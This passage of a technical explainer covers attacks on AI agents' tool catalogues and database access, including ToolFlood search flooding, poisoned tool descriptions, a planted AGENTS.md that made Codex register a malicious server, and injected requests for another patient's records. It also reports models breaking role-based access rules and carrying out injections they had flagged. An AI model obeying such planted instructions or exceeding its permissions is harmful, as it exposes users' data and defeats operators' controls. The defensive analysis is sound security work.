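Jawad and Brunel's attack, ToolFlood, targets one kind of task at a time. The attacker has a set *Q* of sample requests for the task but can't see the agent's embedding model or the rest of the catalogue. A description *m* covers a request *q* if the cosine distance between them, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity, is at most 0.3 according to a stand-in embedding model $\phi'$:

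$$1-\cos\big(\phi'(q),\phi'(m)\big)\le 0.3$$

Let $N(q;M)$ be the number of descriptions in the set *M* that cover *q*. The attacker wants *k* covering tools for each request and can publish at most *B* tools:

$$\max_{M}\ \sum_{q\in Q}\min\{k,\ N(q;M)\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad |M|\le B$$

The minimum stops the count at *k*, since further tools near the same request would be wasted.

An invented example with four requests and *k* = 2 shows how few tools this can take. The numbers are cosine distances, and those in bold are for requests that the tool covers.

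| Tool | "Where is my parcel?" | "When will it arrive?" | "Has the courier left?" | "Why is it late?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake A | **0.22** | **0.25** | **0.28** | 0.41 |
| Fake B | 0.35 | **0.27** | **0.24** | **0.26** |
| Fake C | **0.29** | 0.38 | 0.36 | **0.21** |
| Fake D | **0.18** | **0.24** | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| `lookup_order` | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

Finding the best set is computationally hard, so ToolFlood repeatedly adds the tool that covers the most unfinished requests. It could start with A and then add B, which each cover three requests. The middle two requests now have two fakes each. C covers the other two, so ToolFlood adds it and stops. The three fakes fill all eight places, so `lookup_order` never appears. D isn't needed, although it is the closest match to any single request.

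Covering a request twice doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds. If `lookup_order` were only 0.25 from the first request, it would take second place from C. Domination requires the attacker's *k*-th closest tool to be closer than the closest real one. This is often possible because real descriptions match requests poorly, as the ToolRet results suggested. Across the ten tasks that Jawad and Brunel tested, the closest real tool was on average 0.36 to 0.54 from the request.

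ToolFlood generates its candidate tools with GPT-4o-mini. In each of 1,000 rounds, it picks 20 sample requests at random and prompts the model for ten tool names and descriptions relevant to all of them. The greedy step then chooses from the resulting 10,000 candidates. The model fees came to about 25 cents, and the local computation took about ten minutes on an Apple M2 computer.

### What the flood achieved

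Jawad and Brunel used a version of ToolBench with 11,759 real tools. For each of ten tasks, such as sending text messages or checking air quality, they generated 150 requests, built the attack from 100 of them and tested it on the other 50. The search returned five tools.

Covering all the sample requests for a task took an average of 145 fake tools, equal to 1.2% of the catalogue. They filled all five places in the search results for 91% of the test requests. The attack success rate was about 95% with each of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. The number of fake tools alone doesn't explain this, because when Jawad and Brunel added 200 tools that weren't aimed at any requests, the success rate was at most 1%. It stayed below 5% even in MetaTool, where 200 extra tools doubled the size of the catalogue.

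The 145 fake tools capture only one task. Capturing all ten would take about 1,450 fakes, or 12% of the catalogue, if few of them worked for more than one task.

Jawad and Brunel also adapted *PoisonedRAG* (2024), an older attack on document search that planted five texts for each target question and succeeded 90% of the time in a database of millions of texts. Their version makes one fake tool per sample request, with a description that repeats the request word for word and adds a generated sentence. With 100 fake tools, it dominated 82% of test requests. ToolFlood does better with the same number of tools because each fake tool serves several requests. With 10 tools, ToolFlood dominated 61% of requests and the adapted attack 38%. With 25, the figures were 81% and 72%.

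The evidence on small floods is less consistent than these figures suggest. With 30 tools on ToolBench, domination is 84% in one set of results using GPT-4o-mini's descriptions, but averages only 41% in a breakdown by task, ranging from 16% for financial questions to 72% for air quality. The success rates are closer, at 91% to 93% in the first set and 79% on average in the breakdown. A few dozen tools are therefore enough to capture most requests for a task, but they may not reliably hide the real tools.

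The attacker also has to guess *k*. Jawad and Brunel varied how many covering tools the attacker planned for each request, then tested with *k* = 5 and *k* = 10.

| Planned per request | Fake tools | Domination, *k* = 5 | Success, *k* = 5 | Domination, *k* = 10 | Success, *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 18% | 70% | 0% | 62% |
| 2 | 59 | 50% | 82% | 12% | 66% |
| 5 | 145 | 82% | 92% | 52% | 80% |
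| 10 | 311 | 90% | 93% | 82% | 90% |

Doubling *k* from 5 to 10 can return real tools to the search results for many requests, at least until the attacker publishes more fakes. But it reduces the attack's success rate much less than it reduces the share of lists containing only fakes. The model often chooses a fake whose description closely matches the request, even when it has alternatives. With 28 fakes and *k* = 10, every list included a real tool, but GPT-4o-mini still chose a fake for 62% of requests.

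The attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the agent uses. With 30 tools, Jawad and Brunel prepared the attack on one of two models. They then tested it on three others and, in one case, on the same model. Domination ranged from 69% to 87% and success from 89% to 96%. Preparing the attack on the small all-MiniLM-L6-v2 worked as well as preparing it on OpenAI's much larger text-embedding-3-large. A model trained specifically for tool search was slightly harder to attack than the others. Paraphrasing, lengthening or shortening the requests also made little difference, changing success by no more than two percentage points.

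All three models used to select tools are old by late 2026. A newer model may recognise more bad lists and decline to call anything, but it can't choose a tool that isn't in the list.

Jawad and Brunel limit their claims to open catalogues where an attacker can publish and maintain many tools. Their tests covered ten known tasks and no unfamiliar ones. They didn't simulate a marketplace's reviews, publishing quotas or abuse reports, which could remove the attacker's tools before they do much damage.

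Attackers have already published malicious add-ons at this scale. ClawHub is an open marketplace for skills, which are add-on packages for the OpenClaw agent. The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which seemed to come from a single campaign. The malicious skills made up 12% of the marketplace, about ten times ToolFlood's share of ToolBench. VirusTotal (2026) linked 314 malicious skills to one user. These skills delivered malware, and no one has reported that they were arranged to dominate a search, but they show that a publisher can get hundreds of malicious entries into an open catalogue.

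### Six defences

Jawad and Brunel tested six defences against 100 fake tools, with GPT-4o choosing from five results.

| Defence | Domination | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Prompt injection filter | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Hybrid search | 85.6% | 84.2% |
| Removing near-duplicates | 74.6% | 83.6% |
| Diversity reranking | 40.2% | 74.6% |
| Reputation | 56.2% | 68.8% |
| At most two tools per publisher | 0% | 41.4% |

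The filter, Meta's Llama Prompt Guard, changed nothing because the fake descriptions are ordinary one-sentence summaries that contain no instructions. Hybrid search did little here, contrary to the hope that keyword matching would help more against floods of fake tools than against single ones. The duplicate check dropped any tool with a cosine similarity above 0.92 to one ranked higher. ToolFlood's fakes mostly pass this check because they cover many different requests and so are already varied.

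Diversity reranking goes further. It builds the list one tool at a time from the 50 best matches, and each time it picks the tool *t* with the highest value of

$$0.5\,\cos\big(\phi(q),\phi(m_t)\big)-0.5\,\max_{s\in S}\cos\big(\phi(m_t),\phi(m_s)\big)$$

where *S* is the set of tools already picked. The second term penalises a tool for resembling one of them. This more than halved domination but left success at 74.6%. When the program makes its first pick, *S* is empty, so the closest match wins, and that is usually a fake. For one request about scheduling language practice, the fakes kept first place and three of the other four.

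In the reputation test, the ranking score was 0.7 times the similarity plus 0.3 times the publisher's reputation. Real tools had a reputation of 1 and fakes 0.3, so a fake had to beat a real tool by 0.30 in cosine similarity to outrank it. The attack still succeeded for over two thirds of requests. The test also favoured the defence by assuming that publishers who deserved a low score already had one. A new, honest publisher would presumably start with a low score too.

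Capping the number of tools per publisher worked best. With all the fakes under one account, at most two could appear among the five results, so they could not dominate the list. Attacks still succeeded 41.4% of the time, close to the 40% expected from a random choice among five tools when two are fake. That rate is far too high for a tool that handles money or private data.

### Why the cap needs costly identities

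If the cap allows *c* tools per publisher, an attacker needs $\lceil k/c\rceil$ accounts to fill *k* places. With five places and a cap of two, that is three accounts, so the cap protects the search only if the two extra accounts are hard to get.

In open catalogues, publisher identities are usually easy to obtain. Model Context Protocol's official registry accepts publishers who sign in with a GitHub account, which is free, or prove that they control a domain, which can be cheap. A cap on listings per publisher would have restrained the ClawHub user with 314 skills, but only until that user opened more accounts. A cap works well when combined with identity checks that are harder for an attacker to get past than a sign-up form.

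The catalogue's operators also have to decide what counts as one publisher. Google's similar rule for web search generally allows no more than two listings from one site among the top results. It usually counts subdomains as part of the same site, so an owner can't escape the limit by creating more subdomains. Copying that rule directly would fail in the MCP registry, because everyone who signs in through GitHub gets a name beginning with `io.github`, and the rule would treat thousands of unrelated people as one publisher.

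Caps on the number of tools per publisher can hide honest publishers' useful tools. To handle a damaged delivery, the shop's agent may need to look up the order, create a return label and issue a refund. All three tools belong to the shop, so a cap of two would remove one of them from the results. The shop can exempt its own account, but anyone who steals that account's credentials is then exempt too.

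Catalogue operators can also check published tools for ones that flood the search results. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that runs many queries and flags items that turn up in the results unusually often. The scanner found 90% of planted items while flagging only 0.2% of the collection. Items aimed at a single topic could escape a scan of the whole collection, but scanning topic by topic caught them.

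A large ToolFlood attack might escape even a scan by topic. If 145 fakes fill all five places in the results for each of 100 requests, each fake appears in only about 3.4% of the lists on average, which is within the 2% to 5% that Habler and colleagues give as the normal range. Counting appearances by publisher should work better, since three accounts that filled every list for a task would each hold about a third of the places.

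### Hiding a tool without knowing the request

ToolFlood needs sample requests for its target task. Other work from 2026 shows that attackers can disrupt a search with even less knowledge, but so far only in document search.

In *Someone Hid It!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) pushed existing documents down the ranking by adding ten tokens to each. Their attacker can edit the document, as a contributor to a public wiki can, but doesn't know the request, the embedding model or the other documents. A language model first writes sample queries that the document should answer. A program then alternates between changing the added tokens to move the document away from the queries and changing the queries to bring them back towards the document. The resulting tokens tend to lower the document's ranking even for queries that the attacker never saw.

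On six of seven embedding models, the share of correct documents in the first 25 results fell by roughly 2 to 10 percentage points. On the seventh, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, it hardly changed. A reranker can't recover a document that has dropped off the shortlist, and a perplexity filter couldn't single out the altered documents because they were not improbable enough.

For tools, the attacker would need to edit a real tool's description or other text that the search indexes, such as user reviews. Ten stray tokens would be easier to spot in a one-sentence description than in a long article. An operator who keeps a copy of each approved description can detect an edit by comparing the current description with the copy.

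An attacker who can write embeddings directly into the database can plant vectors that crowd real entries out of the search results. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) grouped stored vectors into clusters and planted new ones near each cluster's centre. The average squared distance from a point to the cluster's centre is half the average squared distance between two random points in the cluster. In many dimensions these distances vary little, so the centre is often closer to a query than any real entry. Planted vectors equal to 1% of the database took between 30% and 81% of the top ten places, depending on the dataset and embedding model.

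Tool catalogues can avoid this attack cheaply by accepting text but not embeddings from publishers and computing every embedding themselves. Re-embedding existing descriptions also removes any vectors already planted. Tool catalogues are small enough to do this often, although Li, Zhou and colleagues consider it too expensive for large databases. At the $0.02 per million tokens that Jawad and Brunel paid, embedding 11,759 descriptions of 50 tokens each costs about one cent.

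### Loading essential tools by fixed configuration

A flood can displace only tools that depend on the search, so developers should use fixed configuration to load the tools an agent can't do without. In Anthropic's API, a tool goes straight into the model's context unless the developer marks it with `defer_loading`. OpenAI uses a setting with the same name, and the model can call unmarked tools immediately. GitHub's Copilot CLI always loads its built-in tools, and a developer can set `deferTools` to "never" for a chosen MCP server. That setting covers every tool the server offers, so it suits only servers the developer controls or has reviewed.

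For security, the choice of which tools to load should depend on how much harm a fake version could do, not on how often the agent uses the real one. An agent may need a tool for reporting a stolen card only once a month, but a fake version could collect customers' card numbers.

Fixed loading also reduces how often the agent searches. Copilot's agent, for example, searches when it needs a tool that isn't already loaded. A loaded tool is always visible to the model, but if the agent does search, the model could still choose a fake instead.

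A company with hundreds of its own tools can't load them all, but it can search its own tools and outside tools separately and give each group a fixed number of places in the results, for example three for its own and two for outside tools. However many outside tools are added, they can then fill only those two places.

Privileged tools shouldn't depend on either search. The shop would load `lookup_order` in every conversation, keep its fixed rule for `issue_refund`, and use search only for optional tools.

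## Deciding which tools may enter the catalogue

Fixed loading and reserved places limit the harm an outside tool can do once it is in the catalogue. The operator can also check each tool before admitting it and reject the bad ones.

The companies that make agent software mostly leave this check to the operator. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) examined eleven frameworks for building agents and found none that inspects a tool's description before passing it to the model. They reported five such problems to four organisations, which rejected all five reports. LangChain replied that its library should pass on tool information exactly as the server supplies it. Microsoft replied that an attacker would already have to control the MCP server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework treats MCP servers as trusted. deepset, which makes the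 Haystack framework, expects users to vet an outside server as they would any other company's API. This advice is reasonable for a company with a few suppliers but hard to follow when an agent searches thousands of tools.

### Who can write what the model reads

| Who | What they can write |
|---|---|
| A tool's publisher | Its name, description, argument text and annotations |
| Whoever runs the server | Changes to all of these after approval, and the result of every call |
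| A marketplace or package registry | The copy of the software that users download |
| A website the agent visits | Tools that the site declares to visiting agents, files written for agents, and ordinary page text |
| Anyone who can edit the agent's configuration | The list of servers the agent connects to |
| The operator's own staff | Rewritten descriptions, search-only text and group summaries |

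The operator can review a tool's name, description and arguments before admitting it, but not its results, which don't exist until the agent calls the tool.

Reviewers can easily overlook the marketplace that distributes a tool. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that the code editor Cursor's marketplace offered a tampered copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026. An Anthropic employee said the copies on the company's own channels were fine. The tampered copy was listed under Anthropic's name, so checking only the publisher would not have exposed it.

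### A planted file that registers a tool server

An attacker who can change the agent's configuration doesn't need to get a tool past a reviewer. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes a file called AGENTS.md that the company found in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Developers put files with this name in project folders to instruct coding agents, which read them at startup. This one looked like ordinary engineering notes but targeted Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

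*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes an AGENTS.md file with instructions near the end for Codex to add an entry to its own settings. The entry registered a tool server, a program that Codex starts whenever it launches. The command that started the server installed a malicious package from npm, the public registry of JavaScript code. Because these settings apply to the whole computer, every later session would run the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened.

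Forever Security's software stopped the installation on the customer's computer before any code ran. When its researchers gave Codex the same file in an isolated virtual machine, the attack worked in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, reports that the file's length and dull tone helped, because Codex refuses a short request to install a package. The researchers also wrote a file for Claude Code, which they found much harder to fool. That file exposed the user's login token in about half of tests by redirecting the agent's traffic rather than adding a tool.

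Nobody knows how the original file reached the customer's computer. Forever Security showed that a web page can save such a file to Downloads without a click. According to David, the news site BleepingComputer tried the demonstration page and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save files there without asking the user, though they show a notification, while Brave asked first. For the attack to work, the user still has to start the agent in that folder, and with Codex, the folder must already be trusted. Forever Security says about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads, but it sells protection against this kind of attack and no one else has checked the figure.

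Project folders can carry their own settings. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex also reads settings files inside a code repository, with some security restrictions, and gives priority to the file closest to the working folder. Google Cloud describes a project labelled as a coding challenge that contained a malicious configuration file that security engines failed to detect for several days.

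Admission checks protect only an agent that can't change its own list of servers. The operator can keep that list in a file that the agent's account may read but not write, and have the program that starts the agent refuse any server missing from it. This is a nuisance for developers who try new tools on their laptops every week, but little trouble for an online shop whose list rarely changes.

### Establish the publisher's identity

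The GitHub or domain check in the official MCP registry shows who controls a name, but not whether a real company is behind the account or what the tool does. A catalogue that checks nothing else leaves harmful tools for someone to find later, as Koi did when it audited ClawHub.

A trustworthy document may refer to a code package or domain name that nobody has registered yet. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a scan of 6,214 websites of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. Many of these sites publish a file called llms.txt, which gives AI systems information about the site. Of the 8,265 llms.txt files the researchers found, 120 pointed to unregistered packages or domain names. The researchers registered a few of these names and uploaded packages that contacted their server when a machine ran them,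 and the first contact came within an hour.

For a tool that will handle private data, the operator should get the publisher's domain and package name from a contract or a known contact at the company, not from the catalogue entry, and check that the publisher owns both. Downloading the software from the publisher's own channel would have avoided the tampered copy in Cursor's marketplace.

### Give each tool a unique name

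Two publishers can each name a tool `track_parcel`. If the agent's software keeps only one definition per name, an attacker may be able to replace a real tool by reusing its name.

Shaikh and Montaruli tested 45 attacks, 14 of which reused a legitimate tool's name. Pydantic AI was the only framework that refused to register the duplicates. The attacks succeeded in 16.6% of its tests, compared with 23% to 26% for most of the other frameworks. Without the 250 tests that ended with this refusal, Pydantic AI's rate rises to 25%, so rejecting duplicate names explains nearly all of its advantage. The test can't show what every other framework would do with a duplicate, because for five of them the researchers' own code merged the two lists of tools and kept the malicious definition. They did this because those frameworks' connectors otherwise failed or dropped one of the two.

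A qualified name prevents collisions between tool names by putting the publisher's verified identity first, as in `com.example.parcels/track_parcel`. The operator's software should add this prefix, because a publisher who could write the whole name could use another publisher's prefix. If the full name already exists, the software should refuse the new tool. Logs and approval rules should also use the full name.

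The catalogue also needs to limit which characters a tool's name can contain. One of the 45 attacks put a line break and a hidden comment in the tool's name. Amazon's Bedrock service, which ran the models, rejected the name as invalid in seven of the frameworks, so it never reached the model.

### Compare the description with what the code does

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) presents a system that collects four kinds of evidence about a tool before admitting it. Each kind takes more resources to obtain than the one before. The last column below shows how they apply to an invented parcel-tracking tool that steals data.

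| Evidence | What it can reveal | In the parcel tool |
|---|---|---|
| Description and documentation | What the publisher says the tool does | It returns a delivery status |
| System calls, the program's requests to the operating system | Whether it reads files, uses the network or starts other programs | It contacts a second, unexplained address |
| A trial run with mock data | What it actually changes or sends | It sends the customer's name to that address |
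| Source code | Behaviour that waits for a condition | It does so only for orders above $500 |

ToolGuardian turns this evidence into simple facts and applies written rules to them. One example rule rejects any tool that can both run shell commands and use the network. The same facts always lead to the same verdict, and a reviewer can see which rule caused it.

Ravindran and Deochake tested the system on eight honest tools and eight malicious versions with the same descriptions and outward functions. The best results came from using everything except the source code, with 88% of verdicts correct and an F1 score of 0.86 for rejections. F1 combines the malicious tools caught (*C*), the malicious tools missed (*M*) and the honest tools wrongly rejected (*W*):

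$$F_1=\frac{2C}{2C+M+W}$$

If the system simply admitted or rejected each tool, the only outcome that fits both scores is that it caught six malicious tools, missed two and rejected no honest ones, which gives 12/14 = 0.86. Adding the source code exposed more dangerous behaviour but also made the system reject more honest tools with broad powers. Sixteen tools are too few to predict how well this would work on a large catalogue, though the result suggests that watching a tool run is worth the effort.

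The method has two limits. A trial run misses behaviour that only a particular input triggers, as with the YouTube helper that altered searches only for one political candidate. If the tool runs on the publisher's own server, the operator also can't observe its system calls or be sure of seeing the code it runs. The shop can still limit what such a tool receives, for example by sending a tracking number without the customer's name.

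### Record a hash and suspend changed tools

A publisher can get an honest tool approved and then change it, which security researchers call a rug pull. *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a database tool whose description changes from read-only to read/write queries. None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined compares a tool's current description with the earlier one.

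A cryptographic hash makes the comparison easy, because even a one-character edit changes the whole hash. At approval, the operator computes and stores

$$h=\operatorname{SHA256}(\text{name},\ \text{description},\ \text{arguments})$$

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. Before hashing a tool's definition, the software has to write out the fields in a fixed order, or a harmless reordering would change the hash. The hashed text should include the explanatory text for each argument and also the annotations, since instructions hidden in annotations succeeded in 24.3% of Shaikh and Montaruli's tests.

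Suppose the shop approves `com.example.parcels/track_parcel` on 1 March. The description promises a delivery status, and the only argument is a tracking number.

| What happens | Hash | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On 1 April, the server adds an argument for the customer's email address | Changes | The software suspends the tool |
| On 1 April, the publisher corrects a spelling mistake in the description | Changes | The software suspends the tool until someone reviews it |
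| The server has sold tracking numbers to a third party since before 1 March | Stays the same | The tool stays available |
| The server starts selling them on 1 April, with the same definition | Stays the same | The tool stays available |

The hash can't detect the sale in the third row because the tool was already malicious when the shop approved it. In the fourth row, the tool's behaviour changed without any change to its text. If the shop installs the tool on its own computers, it could detect that change by also hashing the program files, but it has no equivalent check for code on someone else's server.

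The agent's own software should compare the hashes every time it receives a definition. A central scan isn't enough, because a server could send the scanner one description and the agent another. Waiting for the server to announce a change doesn't work either, because the attacker controls the announcement. The MCP project gave this reason when it rejected one of Shaikh and Montaruli's reports.

Suspending a tool means removing it from the search index, the model's list of loaded tools and any cached plan that calls it. The catalogue should also give the model the operator's stored copy of each tool's description, so that a changed description never reaches the prompt.

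Recording a hash protects users only if software checks it. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw that AIR Security disclosed in September 2026. Plugin marketplaces had recorded the hash of each reviewed version. Four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) requested that version but didn't verify that the code they received matched the hash. Attackers could therefore run their own code on a user's computer without the user clicking anything.

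Jamshidi and colleagues propose that publishers also sign their tool definitions. A digital signature shows that the holder of a private key approved the text and that nobody has altered it since. This would expose tampering by a marketplace, if the operator got the publisher's public key from another source. But a dishonest publisher can sign a harmful update, so the operator still needs its own record of the version it approved.

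### How much a check of the text catches

Shaikh and Montaruli also measured what happens when nobody vets the tools. They gave each agent a harmless task, a legitimate server with five file and web tools, and a malicious server, and they planted a secret in a shared folder. In July 2026 they ran the 45 attacks on 18 models, through the eleven frameworks and directly through OpenAI's API.

The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of 9,215 valid tests. A success usually meant that the agent made a call containing the attacker's address or the secret, or opened the planted file. The secret demonstrably reached the attacker's server in only 12.1% of the successes, but this figure understates the danger. In about half of the successes, the agent called one of the malicious server's own tools, which only recorded the call, whereas a real attacker's tool would have forwarded its contents.

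The average covers very large differences between models. The attacks succeeded in 0.4% of tests with Claude Fable 5, 12.4% with GPT-5.5 and 49.7% with Amazon Nova Pro. Newer models weren't always safer, and the rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the prompt injection but made the call anyway. The attacks were based on published techniques, so some models may have seen similar ones in training and would do worse against a new one.

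An operator could scan descriptions for suspicious patterns before admitting a tool. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for commands that mention tools or web addresses, encoded text, and descriptions longer than 500 characters. It caught 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 honest descriptions. The search for commands caught all 20. Some of the missed attacks had instructions in a tool's results, where a scan of descriptions can't find them. Others had instructions phrased as company policy or written in another language, and some of these were among the most effective attacks. Instructions in Chinese or German, presented as compliance rules, succeeded 66% of the time.

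Jamshidi and colleagues proposed using a second language model to vet tool descriptions, along with signatures and simple rules for blocking suspicious calls. In their tests, GPT-4 blocked about 71% of unsafe calls. DeepSeek blocked 97% of shadowing attacks, in which one tool's description changes how the model uses another, trusted tool, but DeepSeek took up to 17 seconds to respond. These models are old by late 2026, and a current one may well catch more, but it would still judge a tool by what its publisher says about it.

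Scanning every tool is practical, but passing the scan shouldn't be enough to admit a tool. In a catalogue of 1,000 benign tools, Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner would flag about 72 for human review, many of them for mentioning a related tool with good reason.

### Open and closed catalogues

The operator of a closed catalogue must approve a tool before anyone can use it. In an open catalogue, tools appear as soon as their publishers list them and the operator removes bad ones later, so some users encounter a harmful tool before anyone reports it, as happened during the 11 hours in Cursor's marketplace.

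Review takes a lot of staff time. At two hours per tool, one person would need about 11 years to review the 9,650 tools in ToolBench, not counting updates. A closed catalogue will therefore be small and lack the unusual tools that make a large one attractive. Some users may connect unapproved tools themselves. Review also delays good updates. While a publisher's security fix waits for approval, the operator has to keep using the flawed version or do without the tool.

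These drawbacks seem worth accepting for an agent that can read customers' records or move money. Such an agent rarely needs thousands of tools, and the shop could probably manage with a few dozen. An agent that only reads public web pages, has no credentials and runs on an isolated machine can use an open catalogue with automatic scans and hash checks, because a bad tool can do little there beyond giving wrong answers.

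A company with both kinds of agent can let new tools into the open catalogue first and review one only when a team wants it for an agent with private data. Reviewers then spend their time on tools that someone needs and can see how each tool has behaved so far. But a tool's good behaviour in the open catalogue is weak evidence that it is safe, because a malicious publisher can wait to attack until the tool receives private data.

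## Letting an agent query a database

A tool that accepts SQL is harder to review than one that only tracks parcels, because it can do anything its database login permits, from reading one order's status to deleting the orders table. How safe the agent is depends mostly on who writes the queries and which login runs them.

### Three ways to connect an agent

With stored queries, such as EnterpriseDB's semantic aliases, staff write the SQL, a similarity search picks a query, and the model fills in the parameters. With generated SQL, the search retrieves table descriptions and example queries, such as Snowflake's verified queries, and the model uses them to write a new query. An open SQL tool has the fewest limits, since the model can send any statement, read the result and send another.

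| Design | What the vector match decides | What can run |
|---|---|---|
| Stored queries | Which approved query runs | Approved queries only, with the rights of the role that runs them |
| Generated SQL | Which tables and examples the model sees | Any query the model writes, with the rights of the program's login |
| Open SQL tool | At most, whether the agent finds the tool | Any number of statements, with the rights of the program's login |

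When a model writes SQL, the search for table descriptions doesn't limit which tables the model can query. The model can guess that a table called `users` exists, and the database has no record of which descriptions the search returned.

An agent's database login often has far more rights than the person using the agent. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many agents connect through one shared account, so the database can't identify the user behind each request. A user can then ask the agent for tables that their own account can't open.

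### A customer asks for "my last order"

Suppose customer 41 signs in to the online shop and asks the agent about "my last order". The `orders` table holds every customer's orders, and the agent's login can read all of it. The shop has two stored queries that might fit the request. The scores in this example are invented.

| Description | Query | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Show the latest orders | `SELECT * FROM orders ORDER BY placed_at DESC LIMIT 50` | 0.91 |
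| Show a customer's most recent order | `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = $1 ORDER BY placed_at DESC LIMIT 1` | 0.89 |

Staff wrote the latest-orders query for the warehouse. It ranks first by a margin of only 0.02. The agent runs it unchanged and shows customer 41 the shop's latest 50 orders, nearly all of them other people's. Nobody attacked the system, and staff had approved the SQL, but they had not approved it for this user.

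When the model generates SQL, it receives the warehouse query as an example to follow. If the prompt identifies the signed-in user, the model will probably add `WHERE customer_id = 41`, a tenant filter that limits the query to one customer's rows in a shared table. With an open SQL tool, the model has to include this filter in every statement it sends.

In both cases, the model supplies the filter, so anything that influences the model can change the filter. The customer might claim to be customer 42, or a delivery note might contain an instruction to look up someone else. The better stored query has the same weakness if the model fills in `$1`.

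The database can apply the filter itself. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, has a feature called row-level security, which attaches a condition to a table and applies it whenever an ordinary role queries that table:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
  FOR SELECT USING (customer_login = current_user);
```

The `customer_login` column holds the database login of the customer who placed the order. The database gets `current_user` from the connection it authenticated. If the agent connects with customer 41's login, the warehouse query returns at most 50 orders, all of them customer 41's. A generated query that omits the filter also returns only that customer's orders, and a query for customer 42's orders returns nothing. The search may still pick the wrong query, but the result would be an overlong list instead of a data leak.

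Few shops want a separate database login for each customer, so many programs use one login and store the customer's number in a session variable, which the policy reads. A session variable is a setting that lasts as long as the connection. This works with stored queries, where the model supplies only values, but it is risky when the model writes SQL, because SQL can change session variables. In PostgreSQL, even an ordinary `SELECT` can change them by calling the function `set_config`.

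### Taking the identity from the session

Ordinary code can also supply the user's identity before the query reaches the database. The security company Quarkslab built a demonstration medical assistant on Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024. Its tool for reading medical histories took a `patient_id` from the model, so a user signed in as patient 1 could read another patient's record by asking for it.

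Quarkslab then added a rule to the system prompt that the assistant could access only the signed-in patient's records. The same request failed, but when the patient submitted a web page with a hidden comment asking for patient 2's full history, the assistant still retrieved and printed that history.

Quarkslab fixed this in the tool, with code that either compares the requested number with the one in the user's session or drops the argument and always uses the session's number. The second version is better for the shop because the model no longer supplies the number and so can't get it wrong. After the fix, the hidden instruction failed even with the original, weaker system prompt.

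Web developers have long known this flaw as an insecure direct object reference, in which a user can open someone else's record by changing an identifier in a request. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) count it among eight old web flaws that attackers can now reach through a language model. They argue that the model usually carries the attacker's input to software that trusts it, rather than creating the flaw itself.

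The same mistake can affect settings other than identity. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-Y9HESEM8 · supabase/supabase* (2026) describes a flaw in the AI feature of Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases. The server checked whether an organisation had agreed to share data with the AI, but it took the organisation's identity from the request. A user with access to two organisations could name the one that had agreed while working on the other's database, and the feature would send data from that database to OpenAI. Anthropic suggested having the server look up which organisation owns the database.

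### Models break access rules without an attacker

Some developers write each user's permissions into the prompt and rely on the model to respect them. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, 2026) measured how often this fails. It paired questions from three existing benchmarks with invented job roles, each limited to certain tables, columns and operations. The model had to write a permitted query or refuse. The table shows the share of all requests for which the model broke the rules.

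| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| Snowflake-R1-7B | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

Spider has the simplest databases and LiveSQLBench the most complex. Violations also rose with the number of tables a question had to combine. Snowflake's specialised SQL model wrote correct queries for Spider more often than GPT-5 when there were no restrictions. With restrictions, it almost never refused, so it broke the rules on nearly every question it should have turned down.

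Some models worked out the rule correctly in their reasoning and then wrote a query that broke it. Showing a model only the tables its user may read didn't reliably prevent violations either. These failures occurred even though the people asking the questions weren't trying to trick the models. The models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. The main benchmark doesn't test limits on which rows a user may read, so it doesn't measure how often a model would leave out customer 41's filter.

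Fei and Yang conclude that the database should enforce the rules, but they still see a reason to teach the rules to the model. If a sales analyst asks for revenue by department and the model uses a forbidden column, the database blocks the query and the analyst gets no answer. A model that knew the rules might have found a permitted query or explained the refusal.

### Attacks through questions and stored rows

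The early attacks were simple. Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, tested a job-listing chatbot built with LangChain and GPT-3.5. The chatbot's database login could read and change every table. A user could ask it in plain English to change another person's phone number or print the whole table of users, and it would comply. Users could get around rules in the prompt that prohibited such queries.

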